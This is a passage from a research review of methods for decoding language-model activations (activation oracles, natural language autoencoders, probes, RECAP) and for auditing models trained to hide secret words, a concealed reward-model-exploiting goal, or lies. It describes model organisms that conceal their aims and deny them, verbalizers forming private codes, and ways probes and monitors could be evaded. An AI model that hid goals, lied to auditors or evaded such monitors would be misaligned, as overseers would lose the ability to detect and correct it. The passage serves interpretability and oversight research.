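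Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age group, period or native language better from NLA explanations than from the document itself. Paraphrase is a less likely explanation for this result, because a partial paraphrase should be less useful than the original. They used 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays, after removing documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They chose these attributes because knowing them probably helps a model predict the next word, but training as an assistant gives the model little practice at reporting them.

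They expect this advantage only in models about as capable as Qwen3-8B. Testing whether the verbalizer made the inference itself would again require a text-only reader with the same training.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model is better at explaining its own activations than another model is. They fine-tuned several models to describe which inputs activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. To score a description, they used it to predict where the direction would be active and correlated the prediction with the truth. The explainers had trained on sparse autoencoder features, and this test used full activations:

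| Model that wrote the descriptions | Correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a fitted map between the two models | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that fitting | 12.6 |

If the descriptions came mainly from general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter model should have done best. Its poor result suggests that the smaller Llama got something from the activations that the larger one could not. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, did just as well at explaining Llama-3.1-8B. Fitting a map between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and the 70-billion-parameter model also improved the larger model's score considerably. The advantage therefore seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are, and they are most similar when a model explains itself. In the privileged-information study, a LatentQA decoder based on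 Ministral also got at most 20 per cent on activations from Llama, while a decoder based on Llama got 41 to 84 per cent.

A copy of the target model makes the best decoder, but it also shares the target's knowledge, so its correct answers are the hardest to trace to the activations.

### Four controls for the expert's hint

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running oracles without activations and using tasks that text inversion can't solve as standard checks. Together with the other comparisons above, this gives a procedure:

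1. Run the decoder with the same question and no activation. If it scores as well as before, the answers come from its weights or from the question.
2. Insert an activation from another input. The answer should change to suit the new activation. In the strictest version, the words at the decoded tokens stay the same and only the earlier context differs.
3. Give the text to a reader of the same ability, ideally the same model with the same training.
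4. Use cases whose answer is not in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* suggests inputs to which two models respond differently.

For the planet example, suppose a researcher has 100 questions with an expert's hint, and the target model follows the expert on 70. She also trains one copy of the model to defer to experts and another to ignore them, and finds 50 more questions on which the copies give different answers. Pairing each of these questions with each copy gives 100 cases. A text-only reader makes the same prediction for both copies, so it can get at most 50 of the 100 right.

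She tests two oracles by asking which letter the model is about to give. All the scores are invented:

| Decoder and input | Ordinary questions (of 100) | Paired cases (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only reader | 73 | 48 |
| Oracle X, correct activation | 72 | 49 |
| Oracle X, no activation | 26 | 25 |
| Oracle X, another question's activation | 24 | 26 |
| Oracle Y, correct activation | 81 | 77 |
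| Oracle Y, no activation | 27 | 24 |
| Oracle Y, another question's activation | 25 | 26 |

Both oracles drop to about chance without the right activation, so neither is answering from its weights or the question alone. This doesn't show that they can tell what the model is about to do. Oracle X does no better than the text-only reader, and it gets about half of the paired cases right, as it would by always naming the expert's letter. Oracle Y gets 77 of them right, although the text is identical for both copies. It must be using a difference between the copies' activations, though fine-tuning may have made that difference unusually easy to detect.

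These scores cover only predictions of the letter. Suppose the researcher also asks Oracle Y, "Was the expert's choice the reason?" It answers "yes" in 85 of 100 cases when given the correct activation and in 80 of 100 when given no activation. The wording of the question would then account for nearly all of the "yes" answers, even though the oracle predicts the letter well.

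## Can a description identify an activation and still be false?

A verbalizer's output can depend on the right activation and still contain false statements. A high reconstruction score for an NLA doesn't rule this out, because a text can allow a good reconstruction without being true. Similarly, if everyone in an office calls a colleague "the Professor", the name identifies him even if he has never taught anyone.

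### Picking out an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld use this point to argue against using the score to certify explanations. They imagine an explanation in two parts. The first lists apologetic words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry", which help the reconstructor roughly locate the activation. The second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. This claim is about what the activation does, and it may add nothing to the reconstruction. If so, the score would stay the same if the claim were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

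Words that describe an activation's role can affect the score. For example, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations changed the rebuilt vector. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the score depends only on where the words move that vector. For the planet question, "the model is deferring to the expert" could bring the rebuilt vector closer to the activation because it mentions an expert, whether or not the model defers.

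Earlier results fit this argument. Explanations from Chalnev's verbalizer, a "cycle-consistent activation oracle", nearly always identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates. But a rough summary of the topic may be enough to do this if the candidates come from unrelated texts.

Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes close to a direct test. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in whether the explanations used for the warm start were plausible or implausible. After the full training, the FVE was almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68 respectively, but a language model judged 7.6 per cent of the claims plausible in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second. Training on reconstruction had lowered the first figure from 21 per cent after the warm start. Plausible claims aren't necessarily true, and the judge may have been very strict, but the reconstruction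 score clearly did little to favour sensible claims.

### Which claims about the text hold up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on web-style text to find out when its explanations go wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, graded how specific they were, and compared them with the text, though it sometimes misjudged a claim. Claims about themes, such as "the content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty", matched the text more often than specific details such as an alleged quotation.

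Repeated claims were also more likely to be true. The researchers decoded the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token had already appeared at the earlier ones. But the repetitions aren't independent confirmations, because neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer, which can also repeat a mistake, describes all of them.

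Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The reconstruction score therefore contains some information about truth, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

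Šekrst and Geld interpret these results differently. They argue that if the score measured truth, all false claims would affect it equally. They think it measures how close a claim is to the content of the text, and that true claims do best because they are usually the closest. If so, a large effect on the score would still be weak evidence that a claim is true.

The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, though one might expect it to fall if true claims help more. This makes it less likely that the reinforcement learning causes confabulation, but it also means that a higher FVE does not indicate a more truthful NLA.

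All these measurements cover only claims about the input text, because a judge can check those. They don't show how often an NLA is right when it describes a model as deferring to an expert or planning a particular answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for claims a judge can't check, although nothing guarantees that the two rates are related. They also suggest that NLAs report claims about an activation's role in a separate field, marked as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervening on the model.

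### One false claim among true ones

Denamganaï distinguishes identification (telling one activation from another) from discrimination (telling a true account of an activation from a false one). An overseer needs discrimination, but the NLA's training only rewards reconstructing one activation at a time and never compares rival accounts of the same activation.

As a stand-in for a human overseer, Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor, $\mathrm{AR}$. It rebuilds an activation from a candidate account $c$, and the score measures how closely the direction of the result matches that of the original activation $h$:

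$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \cos\left(\mathrm{AR}(c),\, h\right)$$

This gives the stand-in two advantages over a human: the reconstructor has trained with the verbalizer, and the score uses the activation itself.

The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations. The verbalizer's own explanation of each activation served as the true account. This explanation scored higher than the explanations of activations from eight other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

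Another language model then wrote rival explanations that changed a single claim and kept at least 96 per cent of the wording. For example, one explanation described the user's subject as trademark compliance, and its rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The true explanation beat its rival only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The standard error is 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, which is compatible with both a score unrelated to truth and a moderately useful one. All the results come from a single checkpoint. Accounts with one mechanically swapped word lost to the original only 48 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on how the replacement was chosen, which is some evidence that any signal is weak.

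The geometry helps explain why a false word makes so little difference. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by 1.6 degrees, at nearly a right angle to the existing error, so the total error grows only to about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

Denamganaï measured the same increase in error, 0.06 degrees, for rival descriptions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that left every claim true raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, but they also changed more words.

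The comparison assumes that the verbalizer's own explanation is true, which is doubtful given how often NLAs confabulate. If a conversation was about patents, replacing "trademark" with "copyright" would swap one false claim for another, and neither explanation should score higher. Such pairs would pull the result towards 50 per cent even if the score were sensitive to truth.

The cosine may also discard useful information. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output scored 0.90 at telling original explanations from superficially altered ones, while the cosine scored 0.53. Denamganaï has not yet tried this classifier on the false rivals. No one has given the same comparisons to a monitor that reads the conversation, which might handle them easily.

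Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar insensitivity in a larger audit of 1,517 specific claims from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto had a language model change one claim at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction score, where 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. Whole explanations averaged 0.84, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1 per cent of cases.

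The real share is probably higher, because in a control, reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the activations may contain few of these details. Linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6 per cent accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18 per cent for the general topic. If so, a verbalizer would often have to guess the specific facts it mentions.

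### A private code between the two models

False wording can also help the reconstruction. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which words carry information that no human reader would guess. For example, the verbalizer might write "comet" whenever the target model is about to answer (C). The reconstructor would learn what the word indicates about the activation and the score would go up, but a person reading the explanation would conclude that the model was thinking about comets.

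The usual test for such a code is to rewrite the explanation without changing its meaning, then measure the reconstruction score again. The score should drop sharply if it depends on peculiar wording or ordering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictions or cut the text to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove information.

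Dingeto's results for the Qwen NLA show what its reconstructor relies on:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words (such as "the" and "of") | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mainly on content words and changes little when the text is reworded, as one would expect from a reconstructor that reads ordinary English. Denamganaï also found that a paraphrase by another model typically moved the reconstruction by only 2 per cent of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15 per cent. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the two models share concerns word order rather than word choice. But shuffling also destroys the meaning for a human reader, so the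 larger shift may not be evidence of a shared convention.

Despite these averages, about 5 per cent of Denamganaï's paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another activation's account, although a judge considered their meaning unchanged. Reading the paraphrases did not show which ones would do this. The model that wrote them had the same original training as the NLA, so a convention from that training could remain in the paraphrases.

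A bigger gap in these tests is that the content of the text can carry a code. A careful paraphrase would still mention the comet, and a French translation would call it a "comète". The reconstructor started as a copy of a language model that may well treat "comet" and "comète" alike, so the code could survive both tests.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small networks trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description had her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstruction depended on a false word. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

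To test whether these codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the coded facts, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not just worse overall. Unlike paraphrasing the description, replacing the reconstructor can expose a code carried by the description's content.

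It is unclear whether full-size NLAs use such codes, since small models with a fixed vocabulary and a rigid template may develop them more easily. According to Denamganaï, Anurin gave explanations written for one open-weight model to another model's reconstructor. This removed roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning, so that reconstructor could still use much of what the training had added. The loss could come from a code or from ordinary differences between the two models.

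### Rewarding true claims

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing did this for 50 additional steps after a 500-step training run. Claude Opus 4.8 received the original text, four sampled continuations of it, and several explanations of the same activation. It gave each explanation an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9, which then changed the verbalizer's reward:

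$$r = r_{\mathrm{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

The researchers chose $\beta$ so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

An earlier attempt penalised false claims throughout training. The verbalizer then made fewer of them, apparently because it had become vaguer. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA had wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less informative. The short final phase made the text only slightly vaguer.

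The judge's instructions for the final phase were to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. The phase could therefore train an NLA to report the expert's sentence accurately without improving its claims about whether the model defers to the expert. Readers might even doubt those claims less, because they would see fewer obviously invented details elsewhere in the explanation.

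Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. Training raised the reward by changing how the verbalizer structured its sentences, but a separate audit found no improvement in the claims. Sampling five explanations and having a judge choose the most truthful only reduced the rate of false claims from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent.

### Training the target model instead

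Dingeto's own remedy, published in July 2026, changes the target model so that chosen facts are easier to decode from its activations. The method, RECAP, adds linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training. Their task is to predict facts that the developers can label, such as whether a given word occurred in the recent text. The model minimizes its usual language-modelling loss plus the classifiers' loss, with a weight $w$:

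$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{classifiers}}$$

The classifiers might adapt to quirks of the model, so Dingeto measured success with newly fitted linear probes. In the artificial stories, these probes decoded all the chosen facts perfectly. New NLAs trained on the changed models also stated those facts correctly almost every time. No private codes appeared in five runs.

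On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the benefit was smaller. Dingeto continued the model's training to keep 64 chosen words decodable, without measurably worsening its language modelling. Of a new verbalizer's claims that one of these words had occurred, 44 per cent were right, up from 6 per cent on an ordinary version of the model. The probes did much better than the verbalizer, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary version. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probes to check the verbalizer's claims.

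Dingeto also tested this check against deliberate lies. A simulated adversary replaced a true word in the explanation with the false one that best preserved the reconstruction score. These lies lowered the score about 87 per cent less than randomly chosen ones did, so the score would detect them poorly. The probe on the RECAP model still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. However, the adversary could edit only the text, and a model that altered its own activations might evade the probe.

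The method covers only content that developers have chosen in advance. For other words, the probe on the RECAP model did no better than the one on the ordinary model. Most of the benefit disappeared within a few hundred further training steps without the classifiers, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Most of the Pythia results come from single runs, and nobody has tried the method on a model close to the size of Claude.

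Training a model to keep information decodable also requires labels. A developer could do this for the expert's choice, because the prompt states it, but would have no label for whether the model defers to the expert.

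## Can decoders recover what a model was trained to conceal?

Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model defers to experts, but a researcher can train a model to defer to them and deny it, so that she knows the right answer before she runs a decoder. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after lab mice and fruit flies. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective.

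If the secret appears in neither the prompt nor the question, a decoder can't recover it by text inversion, but it could still produce the secret by guessing or from information in its own weights. The results below therefore depend a good deal on how researchers score an answer and which model the decoder started from.

### A secret word

Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues describe these models as 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own secret word, such as "gold", "moon" or "cloud". The secret word never occurs in a model's training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

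Karvonen and colleagues used prompts designed to make the model reveal its secret word, for instance by telling it to spell the word letter by letter. They passed the activations to an oracle with one direct question and counted only the correct word as a success. On this task the oracles scored 21 per cent, while the best earlier white-box method, a variant of the logit lens, scored 4 per cent. The oracles also beat the best text-only method, which has the model complete a user turn that begins with a phrase such as "The secret is".

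A decoder that always answered "moon" would be right for one model in 20. The oracles did much better, but they were still wrong about four times in five. The average doesn't show whether they found a few of the words reliably or most of them occasionally.

Guessing is a bigger problem with another set of models from the same suite, which assume that the user is a man (or a woman) and deny knowing it, because a random guess would be right half the time. An oracle trained only on hidden instructions scored 91 per cent with the best learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each training step, but only 65 per cent with the second best. A high score on this task may therefore depend heavily on the choice of training run.

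Bazzani and Mossing used Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B and scored their NLAs more leniently. A language model read the NLA's explanation and made three guesses at the secret word. If this judge were given a list of 20 possible words, it would be right 15 per cent of the time by chance. Without a list, it would rarely be right by chance, but it might infer the word from clues, such as "moon" from an explanation that mentions tides and the night sky. Giving the judge explanations of the original model's activations, which contain no secret, could measure both effects. These effects matter less when comparing two NLAs, since the same judge scores both.

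Six of the words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag") account for the early-layer advantage that led Bazzani and Mossing to try multilayer input. Unlike some of their other scores, recovery of the secret words kept improving for most of training. They take this as a sign that the activations contain more about the secret than the NLA has learned to decode so far.

### Subtracting the original model

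Most of what an activation encodes has nothing to do with the secret. An auditor who also has the original model can run both models on the same prompt $x$ and subtract one activation from the other:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{orig}})$$

Here $p$ is the token position, and $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{orig}}$ are the weights after and before fine-tuning. The difference contains only what the fine-tuning changed. In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether NLAs trained only on ordinary activations can describe such differences.

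The researchers first tried word analogies within a single model. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the NLA's explanation contained "queen". Over about 30,000 analogies, the explanations contained the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82 per cent for analogies in which the added word ("woman" here) never led the NLA to the answer by itself.

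The researchers then tested Taboo models, 20 for each of four original models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts, such as a request for a story about an Icelandic lighthouse, had nothing to do with the secrets. The NLA wrote four explanations for each difference, and the researchers counted a success if any of the four contained the secret word.

The NLAs named the secret for most of the models. They did best at positions before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that tells the model it is a helpful assistant. A language model's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so at these positions they are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could find the secret there without thinking of a good question or having the model generate any text. However, for a given secret, each of these positions tended to reveal it either almost always or almost never.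 Positions inside the user's prompt revealed more of the secrets, but mostly less than 30 per cent of the time.

The assistant's turn was the least informative part of the input in this study, whereas Bazzani and Mossing had found the secret most often at the start of that turn. The two studies used different target models, and only one subtracted the original model's activations, so there may be no single best position for an auditor to decode.

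Allowing four explanations makes accidental successes more likely. If an NLA habitually writes a certain word in 12 per cent of its explanations, the chance of finding the word in at least one of four is

$$1 - 0.88^4 \approx 0.40$$

A search of each model's explanations for all 20 secrets found that the Qwen2.5-7B NLA mentioned "book" in 40 per cent of its sets of four explanations for models with a different secret. "Song" also appeared too often, but most of the other words appeared far more often for the model hiding them than for the others. This is good evidence that the NLAs were detecting a difference between the models.

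Finding the secret word in the explanations is weaker evidence that an auditor could find an unknown secret, because the researchers knew which word to search for. An auditor would have to pick it out from all the other nouns in the explanations. Bazzani and Mossing's judge is closer to the auditor's position because it has to commit to three guesses.

The October study also trained NLAs further on activation differences. It added a bonus to the usual reconstruction reward,

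$$r = r_{\mathrm{reconstruction}} + \alpha\, m$$

where $m$ is 1 if the explanation contains the secret word and 0 otherwise. Six of the Taboo models supplied the training secrets, mixed with word analogies. On seven other Taboo models, the share of explanations containing the secret rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, now with only one explanation per difference. The explanations seldom contained the other models' secrets, although the NLA picked up a new habit of mentioning "snow". For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10 per cent.

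These test words were new to the NLA, but the game was the same, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of secret. After one pass through the training data, a version with a smaller bonus ($\alpha = 0.5$) produced explanations that mentioned hints, secrets or guessing games at nearly every position, regardless of the input. An auditor using this NLA on an ordinary model might well conclude that the model was hiding something.

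The October study's last comparison used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad advice. An AI agent had to identify the fine-tuning from each decoder's output and was scored from 1 to 5, as in the test that Karvonen and colleagues ran on such models. One decoder was the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues built by combining Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. Another agent had no decoder but could give up to five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original.

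| Bad advice about | Difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

All three decoders beat prompting, but the NLA did the worst of them on average. Its explanations usually opened with a remark about genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent took the repeated remarks about format to be the main finding.

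### Implanted concepts

Researchers can also create a known answer without fine-tuning, by adding a concept to the model's activations. Huang and colleagues did this to test their Predictive Concept Decoder, which answers questions using a short list of active concepts. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, they took one paragraph about the concept and one unrelated paragraph. They subtracted the unrelated paragraph's activations from the concept paragraph's activations, then added the resulting vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed the message "Hi."

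Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts and sampled ten answers. GPT-5-mini classified each answer as directly relevant to the concept, related to it or unrelated. The decoder gave directly relevant answers much more often than either a LatentQA decoder or the target model, which they steered throughout its reply. The decoder improved with more pretraining, and the version limited to 16 concepts per token eventually did as well as one with no limit.

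Neither the message "Hi." nor the decoder's weights reveal which of the 58 concepts the researchers added. But the target model isn't concealing anything, and the researchers choose the signal's strength.

The distance between the layer where a concept is added and the layer the decoder reads may also matter. When Bazzani and Mossing added concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, their standard NLA reported them more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. They chose layer 12 because steering was most effective and coherent there.

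Huang and colleagues also checked whether a person could find the concept without the decoder's answers, by reading descriptions of the 16 dictionary entries closest to the added vector. At least one was usually related to the concept, such as an entry about the word "cowbell" when the concept was xylophones. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary gave more directly relevant entries than the decoder's dictionary, so the decoder's success in answering questions doesn't mean that its list of concepts is better.

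### A hidden goal

Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a goal to conceal, rather than a single fact such as a secret word. The goal is to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, and it explains dozens of the model's odd habits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of this training. In the first stage, the model read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of replies that recommend seeing a doctor.

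In the second stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Researchers can use the other five to check whether the model learned a general goal or 47 separate habits. If it also acts on these five, which it has only read about, a general goal is the better explanation.

An auditor who asks for a few recipes may soon notice that the model adds chocolate, but it is much harder to discover that the chocolate and the missing medical advice have the same cause.

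### The audit with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of Marks and colleagues' paper. The agent could prompt the target model, decode its activations with an NLA, inspect them with a sparse autoencoder and search the training data. The researchers varied which of these tools it had. At the end of each run, the agent submitted a report on the target's odd behaviours and their root cause.

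To win, a report had to establish that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents, or showing internal evidence that the target classed its own behaviour as such a bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the results agreed, then kept the instructions fixed for all the runs.

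Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, the agent won in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with the NLA and in under 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA therefore made a win at least four times as likely, but the agent still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs.

In a typical successful case, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found an explanation that described the behaviour as one of the "known reward model biases". Such explanations were most common at the token that marks the assistant's turn. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

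Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. It still helped when the agent could search the data from every stage of training. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, it often found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing. Agents with only the pretraining data also did better than agents with all of it, who seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

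The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for instance, but none for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both it and the NLA on general text without the invented documents. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included those documents. Such a tool may mainly be useful for searching for incriminating data, which is little help to an auditor who doesn't have the data.

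### Did the goal come from the activations?

Comparing the NLA with the sparse autoencoder is not quite fair, because the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, and its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. Even if an activation encoded only chocolate in a recipe, the NLA's verbalizer could have recalled the study by itself and added it to the explanation, whereas a sparse autoencoder has no such knowledge.

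Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the NLA's head start and interpret the result as NLA training bringing out the model's latent knowledge. For an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, it hardly matters whether the answer came from an activation or from copied weights, but the claim that the model's activations represented reward models when it added the chocolate requires the answer to have come from the activation. One could test this by giving the same NLA activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, that information would be coming from the NLA's weights. The decoders in the Taboo studies avoid this problem because they all started from the original models, which had never learned the secrets.

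The difference between layers is some evidence that the weights alone were not enough. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned specific biases. If these NLAs also started from the model under investigation, as they probably did, their weights contained the same knowledge, so something in the earlier layer's activations must have helped elicit it.

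But this also makes the audit less realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information. Decoding the layer two thirds of the way through, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their main evaluations, would have missed the hidden goal. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and advises caution about the results.

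### Is a planted secret unusually easy to find?

A single secret trained into a model may leave a stronger trace in its activations than a goal that emerges gradually during ordinary training. The Taboo results suggest this because a decoder could find the secret before the user had asked anything, so the secret must affect the activations even when it is irrelevant. The October study measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between unrelated prompts. For the Taboo models, the median shift was between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts about the secret.

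Larger shifts in activations don't always make decoding easier, though. On prompts about the secret, the FVE of the Llama-3.3-70B NLA was 0.24 to 0.39 lower for the Taboo models than for the original model. The NLA had not been trained to handle activations shifted so far.

Mixing ordinary material into the fine-tuning data can weaken the trace. General chat made up 90 per cent of the data for the Gemma Taboo models and the models that assume the user's gender. It made up half of the data for the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on bad advice. Their oracles still recovered some of the secret words, but on the bad-advice models, the agent using an oracle averaged 2 out of 5, compared with 3.18 in the October study. The two studies used different target models, so the chat data may not explain the gap.

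A decoder's success may also depend on how the model learned its secret, which mixing in chat doesn't test. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, includes some models that learned a hidden behaviour from example transcripts and others that learned one from synthetic documents. The paper cites earlier evidence that models trained on synthetic documents may be particularly easy to audit with interpretability tools. This is a reason for caution about the hidden-goal audit, because the first stage of that model's training also used synthetic documents.

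*AuditBench* also found that models with a newly learned hidden behaviour often readily confess to it when asked, which makes them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals its aims. It therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. A decoder that succeeded across all of these combinations would be more convincing than one that found 20 secrets planted in the same way.

Training a model not to confess changes what it writes, but training can also make activation monitors less effective. A decoder that works on cooperative model organisms may therefore fail on other models.

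## Can a decoder show that a model is deceiving or suspects a test?

A researcher who plants a secret word in a model can check a decoder's answer against that word. To check the claim that the model is lying, she would have to know what the model took to be true when it answered, which nobody can observe. Denamganaï connects this difficulty to eliciting latent knowledge, the open problem of finding out what a model knows whether or not it says so. An experiment that labels descriptions of an activation as true or false must either solve that problem or assume it has been solved.

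Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this makes testing circular. To collect a set of lies, researchers must show that the model believed otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect.

### Lies and their look-alikes

Deception here means stating something that the model represents as false, in order to mislead. Suppose a model wrongly answers (C) to the planet question. It could do so for several reasons:

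| Why the model answers (C) | Represents (C) as false? | Aims to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| It has mixed up Saturn and Jupiter | No | No |
| It trusts the expert | No | No |
| Fine-tuning has drilled in (C) as a reflex | Unclear | No |
| It is playing a hopeless quiz contestant | Unclear | No |
| Its instructions order it to answer wrongly | Yes | Unclear |
| It is trying to make the user lose | Yes | Yes |

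Only the last case is clearly deception. A decoder can also wrongly flag a model as deceptive when the text it is processing is about deception. For example, a model that honestly summarises a novel about a con artist will have plenty of deception-related content in its activations.

Most studies do not consider intent. Cooney and colleagues count any false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call such statements knowing falsehoods and say they do not try to detect intent or misleading truths. Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods could not distinguish the cases in the last two rows of the table.

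The reflex is a particular problem for model organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, an earlier model trained to assume that the user is a woman still assumed a man 23 per cent of the time when a task depended on gender only indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the written verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Cooney and colleagues then trained new versions on Qwen 3.6 27B, which used the gender they had been taught in 78 per cent of these cases. This is fairly good evidence of a belief, because training a model only to deny knowing the user's gender would not teach it to choose the matching ending.

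### A probe fitted to instructed lies

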